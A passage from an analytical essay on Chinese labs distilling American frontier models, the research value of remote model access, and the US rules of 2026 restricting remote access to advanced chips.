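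The answers could have mattered a great deal despite their small share. The 1,000 examples in the s1 experiment came to a few million tokens, thousands of times fewer than MiniMax's, and they nearly doubled a model's exam score. Distilled answers demonstrate exactly the skill the student model lacks, whereas pretraining text is mostly unsorted writing that was not written to teach a model. A mark out of ten takes only a token or two but can influence training as much as a page of prose. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three, but it may have been more useful per exchange.

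The answers were also cheap. At $15 per million tokens, the price of output from Anthropic's mid-range model in early 2026, 33 billion tokens would cost about half a million dollars. Even with the cost of the requests added, the total would be far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

Anthropic's evidence has limits. The company competes with these laboratories, wants tighter export controls, and has not published the logs. It also cannot know how each answer was used. Some of the programming requests may have come from engineers who only wanted help with their work.

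US agencies and OpenAI have since made similar accusations. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI, which handle signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal policing, jointly warned about distillation by Chinese companies. They said six companies, including Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.AI), had taken billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, which is consistent with the estimate above. They also said the Chinese government probably knew. At the end of the month OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

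The main disagreement is about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. The agencies call it the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Benchmark scores cannot show how much each factor contributed.

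Cutting off the supply of answers should give better evidence, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic partly did so. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, one person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. If so, American answers matter to Z.AI's schedule, though one anonymous source is weak evidence. Z.AI evidently also has ideas of its own, since that same week it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, and claimed that a new design let the model match others three or four times as large.

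Further delays will be harder to interpret because Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to overseas computing power on 19 November. According to the same source, the restriction could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later.

### A model that can do research

Distillation has a rough counterpart in the 1946 sale, since the Soviets also learned from a finished product. But the Nene could not help them design the VK-1. A customer with remote access to a frontier model can use it for research, such as writing training software, finding the fault in a failing run or suggesting the next experiment. A rival can benefit from this without copying the model or even breaking the rule against training on its answers.

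In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested one part of this work, the choice of experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

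Eight tasks is a small sample, and choosing good experiments is only part of AI research. But Chinese laboratories are short of chips, so they have the most to gain from experiments that use fewer of them.

By a rough calculation, if Chinese models are seven months behind and improve at the same rate (doubling in efficiency every three months), the best of them is about a fifth as efficient as Opus 5.5. It would then be a little less than half as efficient as the best human attempts. A Chinese laboratory with researchers that good would do better to rely on the researchers than on a Chinese model, and access to Opus 5.5 would multiply the value of its experiments by about 2.3. If experiments took half its chips, this would be like having 65% more chips in all (0.5 × 2.3 + 0.5 = 1.65).

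American laboratories get the same gain from their own models. Suppose they have six times as much computing power as Chinese laboratories. If only the American laboratories could use Opus 5.5, their effective advantage would be about ten times. If both sides could use it, the advantage would be six times again. Selling access would therefore leave the buyer behind, but it would remove a part of the American lead that grows as models improve. The share spent on experiments, one half, is an assumption, and a laboratory that spent less on them would gain less.

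A model may also supply some know-how. The Soviet factories had to learn by trial what Rolls-Royce's workers knew and could not be learned by studying the engines. An engineer with a failing training run can describe the symptoms to a model and get advice that draws on thousands of published accounts of similar failures. A model offered to the public is unlikely to contain its owner's unpublished methods, but all laboratories use many of the same everyday skills, and a newcomer would save time by getting advice on them from a model.

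A laboratory that uses a competitor's model to plan its experiments reveals its research programme to that competitor, whereas no Soviet bureau ever showed Rolls-Royce the design of the MiG. The model's owner could also refuse such requests or cut off the service in the middle of a project. A careful rival would do sensitive work with its own models, even if they were worse, or with an open-weight model on its own machines. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges suggest that some companies are not so careful.

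How much this matters depends on where AI research is heading. Rhodium Group describes two camps. Anthropic and many supporters of export controls think that AI able to build its own successors could give the leader a decisive advantage, perhaps within months. They also think that if such AI is as dangerous as they expect, the United States can risk slowing its own work only if China slows too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others see such AI as another step in normal development, and think that tighter controls would only speed up Chinese self-reliance. Anthropic sells models and Nvidia sells chips, so each argues for a policy that suits its business. If the first camp is even partly right, a few months' use of a strong enough model could help a rival more than the engines helped the Soviet Union, and the owner could not undo that help by closing the account.

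### The rules on remote access

The companies wrote the first rules themselves. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Its terms and OpenAI's also restrict customers from training competing models on their models' answers, with some exceptions. Breaking these terms is a breach of contract, but distillation is not in itself illegal. In July 2026 American trade officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of the collection of answers could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no definite promises. Anthropic has terms to cite, which Rolls-Royce did not, but it may have just as much trouble with enforcement in China.

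For years, American export law did not treat remote use as an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. It also held that a company could let foreigners use software on an American server without exporting it, if they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. By the same reasoning, a model's owner exported nothing when the model answered a foreign user's question.

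That position began to change in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which opened the way for H200 sales to China, required buyers to screen remote users of the chips. The same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department license remote access to controlled technology as it licenses exports. Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, have introduced a version in the Senate. ChinaTechNews' opinion article *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) urged senators in early December to add it to the annual defence bill.

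The Commerce Department acted before the Senate did. Its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The bureau's November announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for artificial intelligence.)

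Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company that is based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent company is based in one. A data centre that starts serving such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. One already serving them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. The bureau will consider applications case by case. It exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

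The law firm guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains what counts as significant. The bureau measures chips by total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles, and set the limit at 12 million. An H200 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them, less than a tenth of what ByteDance received in August. Data centres that work together as one have to add up their totals, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer over several linked sites.

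The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

The article in ChinaTechNews compares the rule to a law that licenses the sale of a printing press but does not cover who may book time on it. The comparison goes too far, since a data centre that takes on large Chinese customers needs its own licence. The article is more convincing when it says that enforcement depends on what chip exporters know about a distant data centre's customers. It recommends requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as Egan and Heim proposed in 2023.

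The rule may still have a large effect. According to the article, the Institute for Progress estimates that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI computing power. The Business Times, citing people familiar with Moonshot, reported that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Moonshot could benefit from Washington knowing that the rule hurts Chinese developers, or from its not knowing, so it is hard to say whether these people would overstate or understate the delay.

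In its summary of the rule, the bureau mentions only computing power for training and running advanced models, not requests sent to a model hosted by an American company. A Chinese customer that sent enough requests might arguably have "indirect access" to significant computing power, and the bureau may have to decide whether the rule covers this. The rule also formally removed the export classification for model weights, which was left over from the Biden administration's rule of January 2025. The United States now has a detailed rule about renting 760 chips, but still largely lets OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors decide whether a Chinese laboratory may use their models.
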